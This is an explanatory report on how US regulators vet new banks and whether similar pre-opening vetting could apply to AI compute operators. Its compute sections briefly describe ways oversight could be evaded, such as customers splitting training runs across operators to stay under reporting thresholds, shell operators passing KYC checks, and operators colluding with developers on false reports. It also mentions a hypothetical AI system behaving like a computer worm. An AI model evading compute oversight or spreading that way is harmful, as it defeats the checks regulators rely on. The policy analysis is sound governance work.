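# How new banks are vetted, and whether new AI compute operators could be vetted the same way

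## Why are new banks screened before they open, and which compute operators might be?

A new bank in the United States may not open until regulators have examined its business plan, its capital and the people who will run it. Regulators call it a *de novo* bank, to distinguish it from one that was acquired or converted from another kind of institution. If they approve it, the bank opens under written conditions, and examiners watch it more closely in its first years than later. Firms that run large clusters of AI chips also hold other people's property, some of it dangerous in the wrong hands. Their industry is much younger than banking, and several of the largest firms did not exist in their present form a few years ago. Whether the banking method would suit them depends first on its purpose.

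### What a bank can lose

A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. The deposits are liabilities, since the bank must repay them, and the loans are assets. The bank's capital is its assets minus its liabilities. It belongs to the owners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes it as a buffer that absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. A bank with $100 million of assets that owes its depositors $92 million has $8 million of capital. If borrowers default on $5 million of loans, the owners' stake shrinks to $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If defaults reach $10 million, the bank owes $2 million more than it has.

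The simplest measure of this buffer is the Tier 1 leverage ratio, which divides core capital (mostly common stock and retained earnings) by average total assets. The bank in the example starts at 8% and drops to about 3% after the smaller loss. A bank below 4% is "undercapitalized" and must stop paying dividends and submit a plan within 45 days for rebuilding its capital. Other ratios weight each asset by its risk, so that Treasury bonds count as zero and most corporate loans count in full. Regulators keep the cruder leverage ratio as a backstop because these weights can be wrong. Before 2008, for example, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities in part because they paid more than other assets with the same weight, and the losses were far larger than expected.

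When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays its insured depositors. The insurance does not cover deposits above $250,000 per bank (American Deposits, *Q4 Banking Trends*), so large customers can lose money. The repayments come from a fund that other banks pay into. At the end of 2025, the FDIC collected $3.1 billion from them in regular assessments and $2.1 billion in special ones. A single small failure uses little of the fund. The failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank, the fifth US bank to fail in 2026, will cost the fund an estimated $5.5 million or so (Sanneh, 2026, *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*), while the fund's portfolio stood at $127.2 billion at the end of 2025. The greater worry is a large failure, or many at once. Depositors who see one bank fail may withdraw from others, and those banks have lent the money out.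 The Great Depression is the standard example, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lends to banks that cannot borrow elsewhere partly to prevent a repeat.

Regulators screen banks before they open because closing a bad one later can be too late to prevent losses. Deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to ask whether a bank is sound, and it lets a badly run new bank gather deposits quickly. By the time its loans go bad, the insurer is already liable. Screening before entry makes most sense where a firm can seriously harm people who can't check it, and can do so before ordinary supervision catches up. It is fair to apply the same test to compute operators.

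### Two permissions, sometimes three

A charter is, in effect, a business license, as Scott (2022), in *An Analysis of Bank Charters and Selected Policy Issues*, puts it. It lets a firm take deposits, make loans and manage money on behalf of others. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, grants charters to national banks under a law of 1864. States grant their own. Deposit insurance is a separate decision, which belongs to the FDIC, and nearly every commercial bank needs it. So the organizers, the people setting up the bank, normally have to persuade two authorities. The choice of charter also settles which federal agency will supervise them afterwards:

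| New bank | Charter from | Insurance from | Main federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | FDIC | OCC |
| State bank that joins the Federal Reserve System | State | FDIC | Federal Reserve |
| State bank that does not join | State | FDIC | FDIC |

A bank needs a third approval, from the Federal Reserve, if a parent company will control it or if it is a state bank that wants to join the Federal Reserve System. (National banks have to join.) The process could take a year or more, according to the Federal Reserve's *How can I start a bank?* (2013), and the chartering authority must find that the bank has a reasonable chance of success and will operate safely. Approvals fell from an average of 144 a year between 2000 and 2007 to only 71 in total from 2010 through 2023, according to a January 2025 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, which attributes part of the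 drop to the application process and low interest rates.

Scott points out that banks accept the rules in return for benefits other lenders do not get: the right to take deposits, federal deposit insurance, and emergency credit from the central bank. A government that wanted to charter compute operators would be asking for similar compliance, so far without offering anything comparable.

### Who runs the AI chips

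Training and running large AI models takes more computing power, or "compute", than most firms can afford to build. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, a handful of very large technology companies with data centers around the world. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These firms are long established and already heavily scrutinized, so screening new operators would have little bearing on them.

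Neoclouds are young cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data center capacity according to Epoch AI (2026), which also names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and says there are at least dozens more. Elon Musk put the number above 200 in an October 2026 post quoted in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). These counts are guesses, whereas the FDIC (2026) can report exactly 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions because each of them needed its permission. Some neocloud entrants come from far outside the industry. Burch and Margulies (2026), writing for the investment firm Contrary, mention the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer.

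AI developers sometimes build their own clusters, but most own little hardware. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and both it and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The exception was xAI, which owned most of the hardware it used before SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. A firm that builds a cluster for its own use can therefore be renting it to competitors within a year or two, which complicates any rule that depends on the type of company.

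The word "operator" can be ambiguous, because several firms often share one site. In Ward County, Texas, Ionic Digital owns land and power connections that it once used to mine bitcoin. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes how Ionic leased the site for ten and a half years to Nscale, which planned to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there and sell their use to Microsoft from the third quarter of 2026. Ionic owns the building, Nscale operates the chips, and Microsoft rents the use of them. Microsoft may in turn rent that compute to its own customers, as it does with some of the compute it gets from neoclouds. In that case, Nscale would control the machines, but Microsoft, not Nscale, would know who was using them.

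Firms divide the roles differently at Abilene, also in Texas. Crusoe develops and operates the site, Oracle was to own the cluster, and OpenAI uses it. A regulator screening "the data center" would have to specify which of these firms it meant. The most natural candidate is the firm with day-to-day control of the chips, so "compute operator" here means that firm, whether it serves customers or only itself.

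### What could go wrong

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and nobody can recall the copy. Developers who rent compute keep their weights on the operator's machines, so a bribed technician or a badly configured network can expose several developers at once. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for compute providers, one of which is protecting against this kind of theft. They also warn that a secure data center is not enough if the developer's own systems are weak.

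Chips can also end up serving people who are legally barred from having them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. An operator could buy chips openly and ship them on, or keep them and let a barred user log in from abroad. Smuggling is common enough that Epoch AI separately estimates how many Nvidia chips have reached mainland China in breach of US controls, though a smuggler doesn't need to run a data center. Remote use is harder to see. When a Chinese company rents chips from a cloud outside China, Epoch counts them under the cloud's owner.

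A customer nobody has checked might also train a model with dangerous capabilities, or run one that attacks other computers, such as Heim and colleagues' example of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They think operators could probably tell from billing records and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model, and roughly how much compute it has used. But operators couldn't tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer tested it for safety, without looking at the customer's code and data. Customers could also split a job among several operators to stay under a reporting threshold. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this difficult, because few providers had enough capacity and each new generation of models needed about ten times the compute of the last. That view was reasonable then, but it is less reassuring now that there are more neoclouds,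 some of them big enough to supply leading developers.

An operator's insolvency is the harm that most resembles a bank failure. The lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler told the property news site Bisnow that neoclouds sign 15-year leases on data centers while their own customers commit for three years at most, and sometimes by the hour. If the customers leave, the rent is still due. An operator's failure would also hurt its customers. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. A developer that relies on one operator for that much capacity could not replace it in a week. Customers can also cause problems for operators. The magazine Palladium reports that an expansion of nearly a gigawatt at Abilene fell through after OpenAI revised its forecasts, although the parties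 had already drawn up papers and secured financing.

A commentator in Computer Weekly argues that customers would see warning signs of such a failure and could start moving, because firms do not usually collapse overnight and many neoclouds are publicly traded. This is a fair point for a customer renting a few hundred chips, but less convincing for one that needs tens of thousands when compute is, according to Burch and Margulies, the main bottleneck in AI. Actual failures offer little guidance so far. Genesis Cloud, a Munich neocloud that is reportedly in liquidation according to Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*, was small, with 24 employees.

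An operator's insolvency is at first a financial harm to lenders, landlords and tenants, who signed contracts and could have asked questions beforehand. No public fund covers their losses. Insolvency becomes a public matter only if hospitals, utilities or government offices depend on services that fail with the operator. Theft of model weights, diversion of chips and dangerous tenants are public-safety harms from the start, because the people they threaten have no contract with anyone involved. These harms also make a stronger case than insolvency for checking operators before they open. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and could do so in the operator's first month.

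Bank chartering is largely about whether the business will survive and who pays if it does not. A compute screen that copied those financial questions unchanged would focus on the least dangerous problem on the list. The problems overlap somewhat, though, because an operator running out of cash has reason to cut its security staff and to accept customers it would once have turned away.

### Vetting the operator or vetting its customers

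Banks face both kinds of check. Regulators examine the bank itself before granting a charter, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules then require the bank to verify who its customers are and report suspicious ones. Most of what Heim and colleagues propose for compute is a form of KYC. They want operators to keep records, verify customers and in some cases cut them off, much as banks do to stop money laundering.

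Customer checks would help with dangerous tenants and remote access by barred users. They do little about a careless operator that lets weights leak, and nothing about one that is going bankrupt. They also don't work when the operator and the user are the same firm, since there is no outside customer to check. Heim and colleagues worry about these cases, and about close partnerships between operators and developers, because both sides gain from fast progress and so have a motive to collude on false reports.

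Vetting an operator means checking who owns it, whether its managers know how to secure a cluster, where its chips came from, and whether it can pay its bills. Vetting operators and screening their customers depend on each other. A government that relies on operators to screen AI developers trusts them with a police function, and a shell company set up to serve barred users would fill in its know-your-customer (KYC) forms and serve them anyway. Heim and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that compute providers may themselves need licenses, as operators of critical infrastructure do in other industries, and, in the longer term, prudential rules like those that keep banks sound. But they do not say what an applicant would have to show before opening, or how its first years would differ from later ones.

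No published proposal appears to apply new-bank chartering to compute operators, so the case for doing so has to come from comparing the two industries. US regulators examine a new bank before it opens, then hold it to written conditions for its first few years. The question is whether a government should do the same with a new compute operator, starting before it switches on its chips.

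## How do the OCC and FDIC decide whether a new bank may open?

A new national bank needs a charter from the OCC and, if it plans to offer insured deposits, approval from the FDIC. Each agency now decides in two steps. Once the OCC gives preliminary approval, the organizers may hire staff, raise money and prepare the premises, but they may not yet take deposits. The OCC gives final approval and issues the charter when the bank is ready to open. Organizers spend much of the money needed to start a bank between the two approvals, and few would do so without some sign that final approval was likely.

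### Meetings before the application

The process normally starts with a meeting with the OCC. All the organizers and the proposed chief executive usually have to attend, according to the *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021), the OCC's guide for applicants. A new bank must have at least five organizers, who usually become its first board of directors. Before the meeting, they send the OCC a short description of the bank, their biographies, the proposed amount of capital, and a summary of any deals between the bank and its insiders. FDIC staff may also attend, so the organizers can hear both agencies' concerns at once.

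Organizers can also send the FDIC a draft of their proposal and expect comments within about 60 days. The OCC offers no such review, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The FDIC's review is useful because both agencies now expect an application to be nearly complete when it arrives.

### The application and the completeness check

The organizers can file the same application with both agencies. The main part is the business plan. The application must also describe what the bank will pay its insiders, any contracts it has with them, and which work it will outsource. Every organizer, director, executive officer and holder of 10% or more of the voting stock submits a biographical and financial report and fingerprints, which the OCC sends to the FBI. The organizers certify that they have not misstated or left out anything material, and a false statement can bring criminal penalties.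 They also publish a notice in a local newspaper, after which anyone has 30 days to comment or ask for a hearing.

OCC staff next check that the file is complete. The OCC's *Filing Decision Process* (Bulletin 2026-27, 2026) warns applicants that the agency will return a materially deficient file, such as one missing a biographical report, before doing any meaningful work on it. The OCC may also return a file later if it asks for more information and the replies don't answer its questions. Organizers have to define every product "with particularity", explain how the bank will run it, and describe who will manage the risks.

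The 2026 bulletin looks more like a decision to enforce an old expectation than a new rule. The 2021 manual already said that an application should stand on its own and that suggesting fixes was not the OCC's job. The OCC sounded more relaxed in its 2017 draft guidance for financial technology companies, *Evaluating Charter Applications From Financial Technology Companies*, which called applying "an iterative process" and promised an open dialogue, but that passage mostly concerned talks before filing.

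### The tests

The OCC's tests are in 12 CFR 5.20, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Rules, Policies, and Procedures for Corporate Activities* (2026), the government's running text of these rules, lists six. The FDIC's seven factors come from a statute, 12 USC 1816, which FindLaw's *Factors to be considered* reproduces. The two lists largely cover the same ground:

| Subject | OCC test | FDIC factor |
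|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | Organizers are familiar with national banking laws and regulations | No separate factor |
| Management | Managers and directors are competent, with experience relevant to the planned services | General character and fitness of the management |
| Capital | Capital is sufficient for the projected volume and type of business | Adequacy of the capital structure |
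| Profit | The bank can reasonably expect to become and stay profitable | Future earnings prospects |
| Safety | The bank will operate in a safe and sound manner | Risk to the Deposit Insurance Fund |
| Name | The name does not misrepresent the bank or its services | No separate factor |
| History | No separate test | Financial history and condition |
| Community | No separate test among the six | Convenience and needs of the community |
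| Legal powers | No separate test among the six | Whether the bank's corporate powers fit the purposes of the deposit insurance law |

The gaps in the table are smaller than they look, because the OCC may also consider the FDIC's factors, including the risk to the insurance fund. A separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, requires the OCC to consider how an insured bank plans to meet the credit needs of its whole community.

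A new bank has no history, so FDIC examiners use the history factor mainly to ask whether the backers could support the bank with more money and whether its first big purchases, such as a building, are sensible. The FDIC's *Applications* (2025), a chapter of its manual for examiners, tells them not to give much weight to past bank failures in the same town. The chapter ranks management and capital as the most important factors for a new bank.

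The OCC and FDIC ask nearly the same questions, but they have different stakes in the answers. The OCC will have to supervise the bank, and the FDIC will have to pay its depositors if it fails. Either agency can stop an insured national bank from opening. They try to save effort by investigating together, and the FDIC may rely on the OCC's background checks.

### The business plan

The plan must cover three years, or longer if the bank will need more time to become stably profitable. It describes the bank's products, likely customers and competition. It also includes projected balance sheets and income statements, with the assumptions behind them. The organizers must identify the main risks and explain which staff and systems will control them.

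The OCC wants the organizers to provide best-case and worst-case scenarios, and an alternative strategy in case the bank doesn't develop as planned. Deposits might grow too slowly to cover the rent, or so fast that the bank needs more capital than it raised. Interest rates might move, or marketing might cost twice as much as expected. The organizers must explain what they would change in such cases and where they could realistically find more capital.

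OCC staff check whether the assumptions are reasonable and consistent with the rest of the application. FDIC examiners also estimate for themselves how much the bank will attract in deposits in each of its first three years, using population figures, local economic data, the growth of nearby banks and conversations with local bank managers. According to the manual, their figures may differ considerably from the organizers' forecasts, which are often influenced by how much capital the organizers propose to raise.

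The deposit estimate for the third year matters most, because examiners use it to judge both capital and earnings. Organizers can make their capital look ample by forecasting low deposits, but that also makes profits look less likely. An independent estimate makes it harder for them to pick the forecast that best supports their case.

Examiners then estimate income and expenses, partly by comparing the forecasts of other recently opened banks with what those banks later earned. New banks usually lose money for at least the first year, so examiners expect the organizers to show that earnings will be adequate within a reasonable period, normally three years.

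This works best for an ordinary bank in an ordinary town, because examiners can compare it with similar banks. Few banks are comparable to one with a new kind of business, so examiners depend more on what its organizers tell them. *Bank Charter Update* (Chorazak, Freas and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, advises such applicants to supply more detail than usual.

### Capital

The OCC requires a new bank to hold capital in proportion to its size, rather than setting one minimum amount for all new banks. The bank's Tier 1 leverage ratio must be at least 8% for its first three years, or until the OCC expects it to stay profitable. An established bank counts as undercapitalized if its ratio falls below 4%. The FDIC also normally looks for 8%, and for more than $2 million of initial capital after the bank has paid its preopening expenses.

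Suppose organizers raise $20 million and expect to lose $4 million before the bank makes money. At a capital ratio of 8%, the remaining $16 million would support average total assets of $200 million. If an FDIC examiner thinks the bank will grow to $250 million by the third year, it will need $20 million in capital. The organizers must then find another $4 million or plan to grow more slowly.

The OCC generally asks for more capital if a bank will take on more risk by offering a narrow or nontraditional range of products, trying an unproven strategy or entering a very competitive market. A community bank with familiar products and an experienced team would usually not have to meet a higher requirement.

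The OCC also considers who is putting up the money. Directors should buy enough stock, relative to their means, to show that they are committed to the bank. If the bank has no parent company, its directors are often the main source of extra capital when something goes wrong. Insiders may not buy shares at a lower price than other investors, since that would give them control out of proportion to what they had risked. The FDIC never approves an application if the organizers have promised a consultant a fee that depends on winning approval, and the OCC generally treats such a fee as grounds for denial.

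### The people

The OCC judges managers and directors against the particular bank they propose to run. The chief executive should have managed a bank successfully, or served as an officer of a similar firm, in areas that matter to the new bank's strategy. Other executives need strong experience relevant to their jobs. Someone the OCC objects to as chief lending officer might still be acceptable in another role, or in the same role at a different bank. Directors don't all have to be bankers, but as a group they need to understand the business well enough to challenge its managers. If the organizers have little banking experience, the senior executives must make up for it.

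FDIC examiners assess each director and officer, then rate the team as a whole. The team's rating must be equivalent to a 2 or better on the scale regulators use for operating banks, where 1 is the best. Examiners consider experience, honesty, personal finances and knowledge of the local economy. The OCC and FDIC also evaluate pay, because a bonus based only on growth would reward managers for lending recklessly.

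Under 12 CFR 5.20, the OCC evaluates the plan and the organizers together, and its opinion of one may affect its opinion of the other. This makes sense because a new bank has no track record, so the plan is the best available sample of the organizers' work. The plan's success also depends on the people carrying it out. An experienced team, for example, might manage rapid growth in business loans that beginners could not. The OCC generally denies applications with poor plans, partly because a poor plan suggests that the organizers could not run a bank. It expects a stronger plan and stronger organizers where the local economy is weak or competition is intense.

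Strength in one area can sometimes make up for weakness in another. The OCC may accept a gap in the organizers' experience if the executives are strong, but it may reject an application for a single serious flaw, such as unrealistic earnings forecasts. The FDIC is a little stricter. It normally requires a bank to satisfy all seven factors, and its examiners excuse a deficiency only if it is minor and conspicuous strengths elsewhere outweigh it. An applicant that satisfies all seven is entitled to insurance.

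### Field investigation and interviews

Lawyers and consultants often help write these applications, so a good plan does not prove that the organizers understand it. Regulators therefore interview the organizers. The OCC conducts a field investigation for every independent group and for most banks with an established parent company. Its examiners question the organizers, executives and main shareholders to find out whether the group can carry out the plan, whether the executives can do so safely, and whether the forecasts are realistic for the market. They also look for major unreported changes.

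The investigators may visit community groups, local officials and competitors to find out whether the area would support another bank. At the end they meet the organizers and describe their findings in general terms. But FDIC examiners cannot hint at their recommendation or discuss the applicant's chances unless a regional director authorizes it.

Applicants that regulators already know can get approved faster. If the parent of a proposed full-service bank already controls an eligible bank in good standing, the new bank automatically receives preliminary approval 45 days after the OCC receives the application or 15 days after the public comment period closes, whichever is later. The OCC can stop the automatic approval if it sees a significant problem or if the new bank would offer materially different services.

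### The OCC's four possible responses

For other applicants, the OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) said that it had done so "in many cases". Under 12 CFR 5.13, as the bulletin restates it, the agency can respond in four ways:

- It approves a filing that meets the legal and policy criteria.
- It approves a filing with conditions if these are needed to make the bank safe or to keep it within the law.
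- It denies a filing if it has a significant supervisory or compliance concern, if approval would conflict with law or policy, or if the applicant has failed to supply information that the OCC requested.
- It returns a filing as materially deficient, without a decision, if there is too little information to apply the criteria.

The OCC attaches some standard conditions to every new charter it approves. The approval letter also lists what the organizers must have in place before opening, such as written policies, vendor contracts and approvals from other agencies.

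The line between a denial and a return is less clear, because an applicant that ignores a request for information could receive either. A denial comes with written reasons, and the OCC plans to publish every denial. It has announced no such plan for returned applications. The published denials will show why some banks failed the tests, but they will leave out applicants that were never tested. Chorazak and colleagues count two denials in the summer of 2026, soon after the bulletin.

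The organizers can try again after either response. They can also appeal an OCC decision to the agency's head of licensing or its ombudsman. Under the U.S. Code, only the FDIC's Board of Directors can turn down an applicant to that agency.

### The FDIC's two phases

The FDIC adopted its own two-step procedure in August 2026. Banking Dive reports that the agency called it generally consistent with the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which directs banking regulators to streamline applications for new banks. The act became law on July 11, 2026 without the president's signature, as Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) explains. The procedure covers applications that arrive after August 15, 2026, and Davis Polk describes its timetable:

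| Time | What the FDIC does |
|---|---|
| Within 3 business days of the application | Confirms that it has the application |
| Within 30 days | Reviews the file, asks for missing information and starts background checks |
| Within 90 days | Interviews the organizers |
| Within 120 days | Issues a contingent authorization, if it is satisfied, with a list of conditions to meet before opening |
| Within 12 months of that authorization | Reviews the remaining documents and makes a final decision |
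| Within 6 months of final approval | Examines the bank and issues its insurance certificate |

Contingent authorization resembles the OCC's preliminary approval. It shows the organizers that the FDIC is satisfied so far, but it does not guarantee insurance. The FDIC's notice *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026) says most applicants will be able to apply to both agencies at the same time.

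In the first 120 days, the FDIC concentrates on the bank's plan, people and owners. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Announces New Deposit Insurance Application Process* (2026) lists what the agency expects: a full business plan with financial projections, the ownership structure, how the bank will raise its capital, and reports on its officers, directors and main shareholders. Organizers can leave employment agreements, important vendor contracts, final policies and the results of the capital raise until the second phase. They can therefore find out whether the FDIC accepts the basic idea before they pay for most of the rest.

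A quicker first answer requires applicants to do more work before filing. Chorazak and colleagues advise them not to leave gaps in the application and expect to fill them over repeated rounds of questions. They and Davis Polk agree that the tests are no easier than before.

In its 2025 chapter, the FDIC warns organizers not to sign a noncancelable lease or construction contract before it approves their application. Under the new timetable, that approval could come a year after contingent authorization. A lease that organizers can cancel if a regulator turns them down may cost more, but it would protect them during the wait.

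It is too early to know how much faster the procedure will be, because the first applications under it do not reach their 120th day until mid-December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thinks it is entirely possible that contingent authorizations will not follow. Davis Polk points out that the FDIC has not explained whether it will deny, return or leave pending the application of a bank that isn't ready after 120 days. The two agencies do not have to decide at the same time, so a bank could have the OCC's preliminary approval and still be waiting for the FDIC's.

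### From preliminary approval to opening day

During the organization phase, between preliminary approval and opening, the organizers elect a board, hire the remaining managers and staff, write policies and test the computer systems. They have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. If they miss either deadline, the OCC's approval expires unless the agency grants an extension. It normally grants one only for delays outside the organizers' control, such as a late building permit. Until the bank opens, investors' money sits in an escrow account at an unrelated bank, and the organizers must return it if the approval expires.

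The capital deadline also tests the plan, because the OCC treats a failure to raise the money within a year as a sign that the market does not support the bank. Investors have a reason to look closely at the plan because they are risking their own money. But they may be wrong, or the economy may have turned against new banks.

The organizers must promptly tell the OCC about significant changes, such as a new chief executive, the loss of a director, different main shareholders or a change in the products. The OCC can then let the work continue, add conditions or revoke its approval. If the bank now differs greatly from the one in the application, the organizers may have to start again. Without these rules, a group could win approval with an experienced team and a cautious plan, then open with a less experienced team and a riskier plan.

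The last major check is the preopening examination. The organizers request it at least 60 days before they hope to open, and OCC examiners visit at least 14 days before that date. Under its new procedure, the FDIC conducts the examination at least 30 days before the planned opening, and the agencies intend to coordinate. Examiners check whether the directors and managers are ready to start and whether the bank can measure and control its risks. They also review how the bank will supervise vendors, and the OCC checks the list of shareholders against the share purchases that the organizers and directors promised to make. If the computer systems don't work or the premises aren't ready, the bank has to fix them before it opens. The OCC sometimes shortens or skips this examination for a bank whose parent it knows well.

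Once the examiners' concerns are settled and the other agencies have approved the bank, the OCC grants final approval and issues the charter. The bank can then take deposits, though the conditions that cover its first years still apply. The OCC can nullify its approval even after the bank opens if it finds that the organizers misrepresented or left out something material in their application.

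## What gets an application refused, and how much is left to discretion?

In the summer of 2026 the OCC denied charter applications from Wise, a London-based payments company, and bunq, a Dutch online bank, and published its reasons. Published denials are rare. Chorazak and colleagues call the Wise decision the first denial under the current administration. Pizzolato (2026), in *How Wise's OCC rejection creates demand for bank AML experts*, describes it as the OCC's first public denial of a fintech (financial technology company), after the agency had approved more than two dozen charter applications that year.

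Wise failed two of the OCC's six tests, and bunq failed five:

| OCC test | Wise | bunq |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | Not met | Not met |
| Management | Not met | Not met |
| Capital | No finding | Not met |
| Profit | No finding | Not met |
| Safety | No separate finding | Not met |
| Name | No finding | No finding |

The OCC also concluded that Wise had not shown its bank would obey the law. This requirement comes from the agency's general chartering principles rather than the six tests, but failing to meet it hurt Wise's application the most.

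### Wise and the record of its group

Wise already moved money for American customers as a licensed money transmitter in 48 states, but it relied on banks to reach the payment system. It wanted to open its own bank, Wise National Trust in Austin, Texas, which might have obtained an account at the Federal Reserve. The bank would have offered accounts in several currencies, payment processing and some fiduciary services, which involve managing customers' property with a legal duty to act in their interest. It would not have had deposit insurance, so the OCC did not consider the FDIC's factors.

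Wise applied in June 2025. On July 9, less than a month later, its US company entered into a consent order with several states over its defenses against money laundering. According to the order, the company had weak procedures for investigating suspicious activity, monitored transactions with unreliable data, and filed reports to the authorities late. It also had not arranged independent reviews often enough or promptly fixed problems that examiners and its own auditors had found. Wise agreed to pay a $4.2 million penalty, and California issued a further order.

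The OCC wrote in its denial letter, *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), that such orders are important but "do not ultimately control" its decisions. Wise's proposed bank planned to adopt the group's anti-money-laundering program and rely heavily on the group to run it, so the OCC judged the whole group's program. It decided that the bank could not have an effective program until Wise had repaired the group's. Banks must also meet stricter anti-money-laundering rules than money transmitters. The OCC acknowledged that many applicants face stricter rules when they become banks, but Wise had a record of failing to meet the easier ones.

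The OCC also found that the organizers were part of the group's long-standing problems and had chosen directors and managers with too little experience of money-laundering controls. Wise's US company had never done fiduciary work, and the proposed managers and directors did not know enough about it or its rules. Every finding in the letter concerns either money-laundering controls or fiduciary experience.

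It is hard to tell how much the consent order mattered. Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the OCC would not have taken over a year if the order alone had been enough for a refusal (Seay, 2026). That is plausible, but the OCC may also have been giving Wise time to improve. Wise said it had made changes in response to the agency's feedback and that the letter referred to "historical issues" with the original application, while the OCC described "continuing noncompliance". Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because the OCC relied partly on unpublished information from other regulators.

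### bunq and its numbers

bunq's troubles were mostly in its own plan. It wanted to open a bank in New York that would take deposits and issue unsecured credit cards, earning most of its money from monthly subscriptions and card fees. Its Dutch bank issues only secured cards, for which the customer puts up money or other property that the bank can take if the bill goes unpaid. With an unsecured card, the bank has no such protection.

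bunq's application proposed $50 million of initial capital from the personal holdings of Ali Niknam, the majority owner. According to the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026), other information pointed to a dividend from the Dutch bank instead. The OCC asked about this in writing and in interviews, but never got a clear account of where the money would come from or proof that it would be available. bunq then raised the figure to $58.3 million without explaining what had changed or who would supply the extra $8.3 million.

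The OCC thought the amount was too small anyway, largely because of bunq's estimates of bad debts. A lender sets aside an allowance for the loans it expects to lose. If a bank with $200 million of card loans sets aside 4% and loses 8%, the extra $8 million comes out of its earnings and, if they are not enough, its capital. bunq based its forecast of late payments on its European business. Its allowance was lower than those of other credit card banks the OCC supervises, and the OCC did not find the assumptions behind it credible. bunq raised the allowance in later projections, again without supporting analysis. The OCC also thought bunq had budgeted too little to attract American customers who had never heard of it.

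None of the proposed managers or directors had experience with unsecured credit cards. Some organizers had worked in banks, but in specialized areas such as wealth management and information technology. The proposed chief executive knew little about US banking law, planned to work part-time, and expected to spend most of the year outside the United States. The OCC believed this team could not oversee the bank's main product.

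The OCC also looked at the Dutch bank's results. The bank opened in 2015 but did not have a full year of profit until 2023, and that profit was apparently due in large part to changes in European interest rates. Its profits fell when rates declined in 2024 and 2025. The OCC concluded that subscription fees alone might not support the business.

Because bunq planned to take insured deposits, the OCC also considered the FDIC's factors, and found against bunq on four of them. One was the general character and fitness of the management. The OCC based that finding on inconsistencies in what bunq's managers had told it. The OCC did not list them, but the clearest example in the letter is the changing account of the capital.

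### The evidence that decided the cases

In both cases the OCC looked at related companies as well as the new bank. Under its rules, it relies mainly on a sponsor's resources and record when an existing holding company is behind the application, as in Wise's case. bunq's holding company was new and had no record, so the OCC skipped that assessment. It still considered the Dutch bank's history because the business plans were similar and the same person would control both banks, so an applicant can't avoid its group's record by adding a new holding company.

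The comparison with other card banks mattered because bunq had no American results to check its forecasts against. The OCC could judge the allowance too low only because it already supervised similar banks and had their figures. A new regulator of AI compute operators would not have such figures at first, though it could check the records of an applicant's affiliates from the start.

The OCC tested bunq's consistency without outside data by comparing its application with later submissions and with what managers said in interviews. bunq improved its numbers twice, and both times the OCC objected that no analysis supported the improvement. An applicant may correct a forecast, but it has to explain why the old one was wrong.

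The OCC did not publish the peer banks' allowances, how much capital would have been enough for bunq, or how much fiduciary experience Wise needed. Later applicants can learn from the letters which issues matter, but not what would be enough to pass. The January 2025 post by practitioners on the CLS Blue Sky Blog criticized this kind of uncertainty. It called for the agencies to define a reasonable chance of success, and argued that a "realistic" plan often meant one that matched the agency's own unpublished view of the market.

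Clearer standards would help honest applicants, but they would also help organizers who write their forecasts to match the standards. If the OCC announced that card banks must set aside 8%, many organizers would put 8% in their plans, and the OCC would still have to judge whether they understood the number.

### Most failed applications are never denied

The record contains few denials because applicants usually withdraw first. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) gives yearly applications and approvals since 1990, but does not separate denied applications from those withdrawn or returned as incomplete. The FDIC's *Transparency & Accountability* gives more detailed figures, but only for a year at a time. Vedder Price's *Phoenix Rising* provides some older FDIC figures, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog post lists the results of 15 fintech applications to the OCC.

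| Applications | Total | Approved | Withdrawn | Returned | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, new banks, 1990–2008 | 1,236 | 1,025 (83%) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OCC, new banks, 2009–2024 | 85 | 47 (55%) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OCC, new banks, January 2025 to August 5, 2026 | 40 | 21 (53%), with some pending | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OCC, fintechs, 2017 to January 2025 | 15 | 7 (47%) | 8 (53%) | None listed | None listed |
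| FDIC, deposit insurance, 2011–2017 | 30 | 6 (20%), with 14 pending | 10 (33%) | Not given | Not given |
| FDIC, deposit insurance, year to April 30, 2026 | 16 | 14 (88%) | 2 (13%) | 0 | 0 |

After 2008, the OCC's approval rate fell, and applications dropped from about 65 a year to about five. If mainly weak applicants had given up, the approval rate should have risen. The OCC may have become stricter, or the remaining applicants may have had more unusual plans, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

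In the list of fintechs, applications that ended in withdrawal took an average of 357 days, compared with 144 days for those that ended in approval. One applicant waited 997 days before withdrawing. Four of the seven approvals later expired, one of them after the applicant had bought an existing bank.

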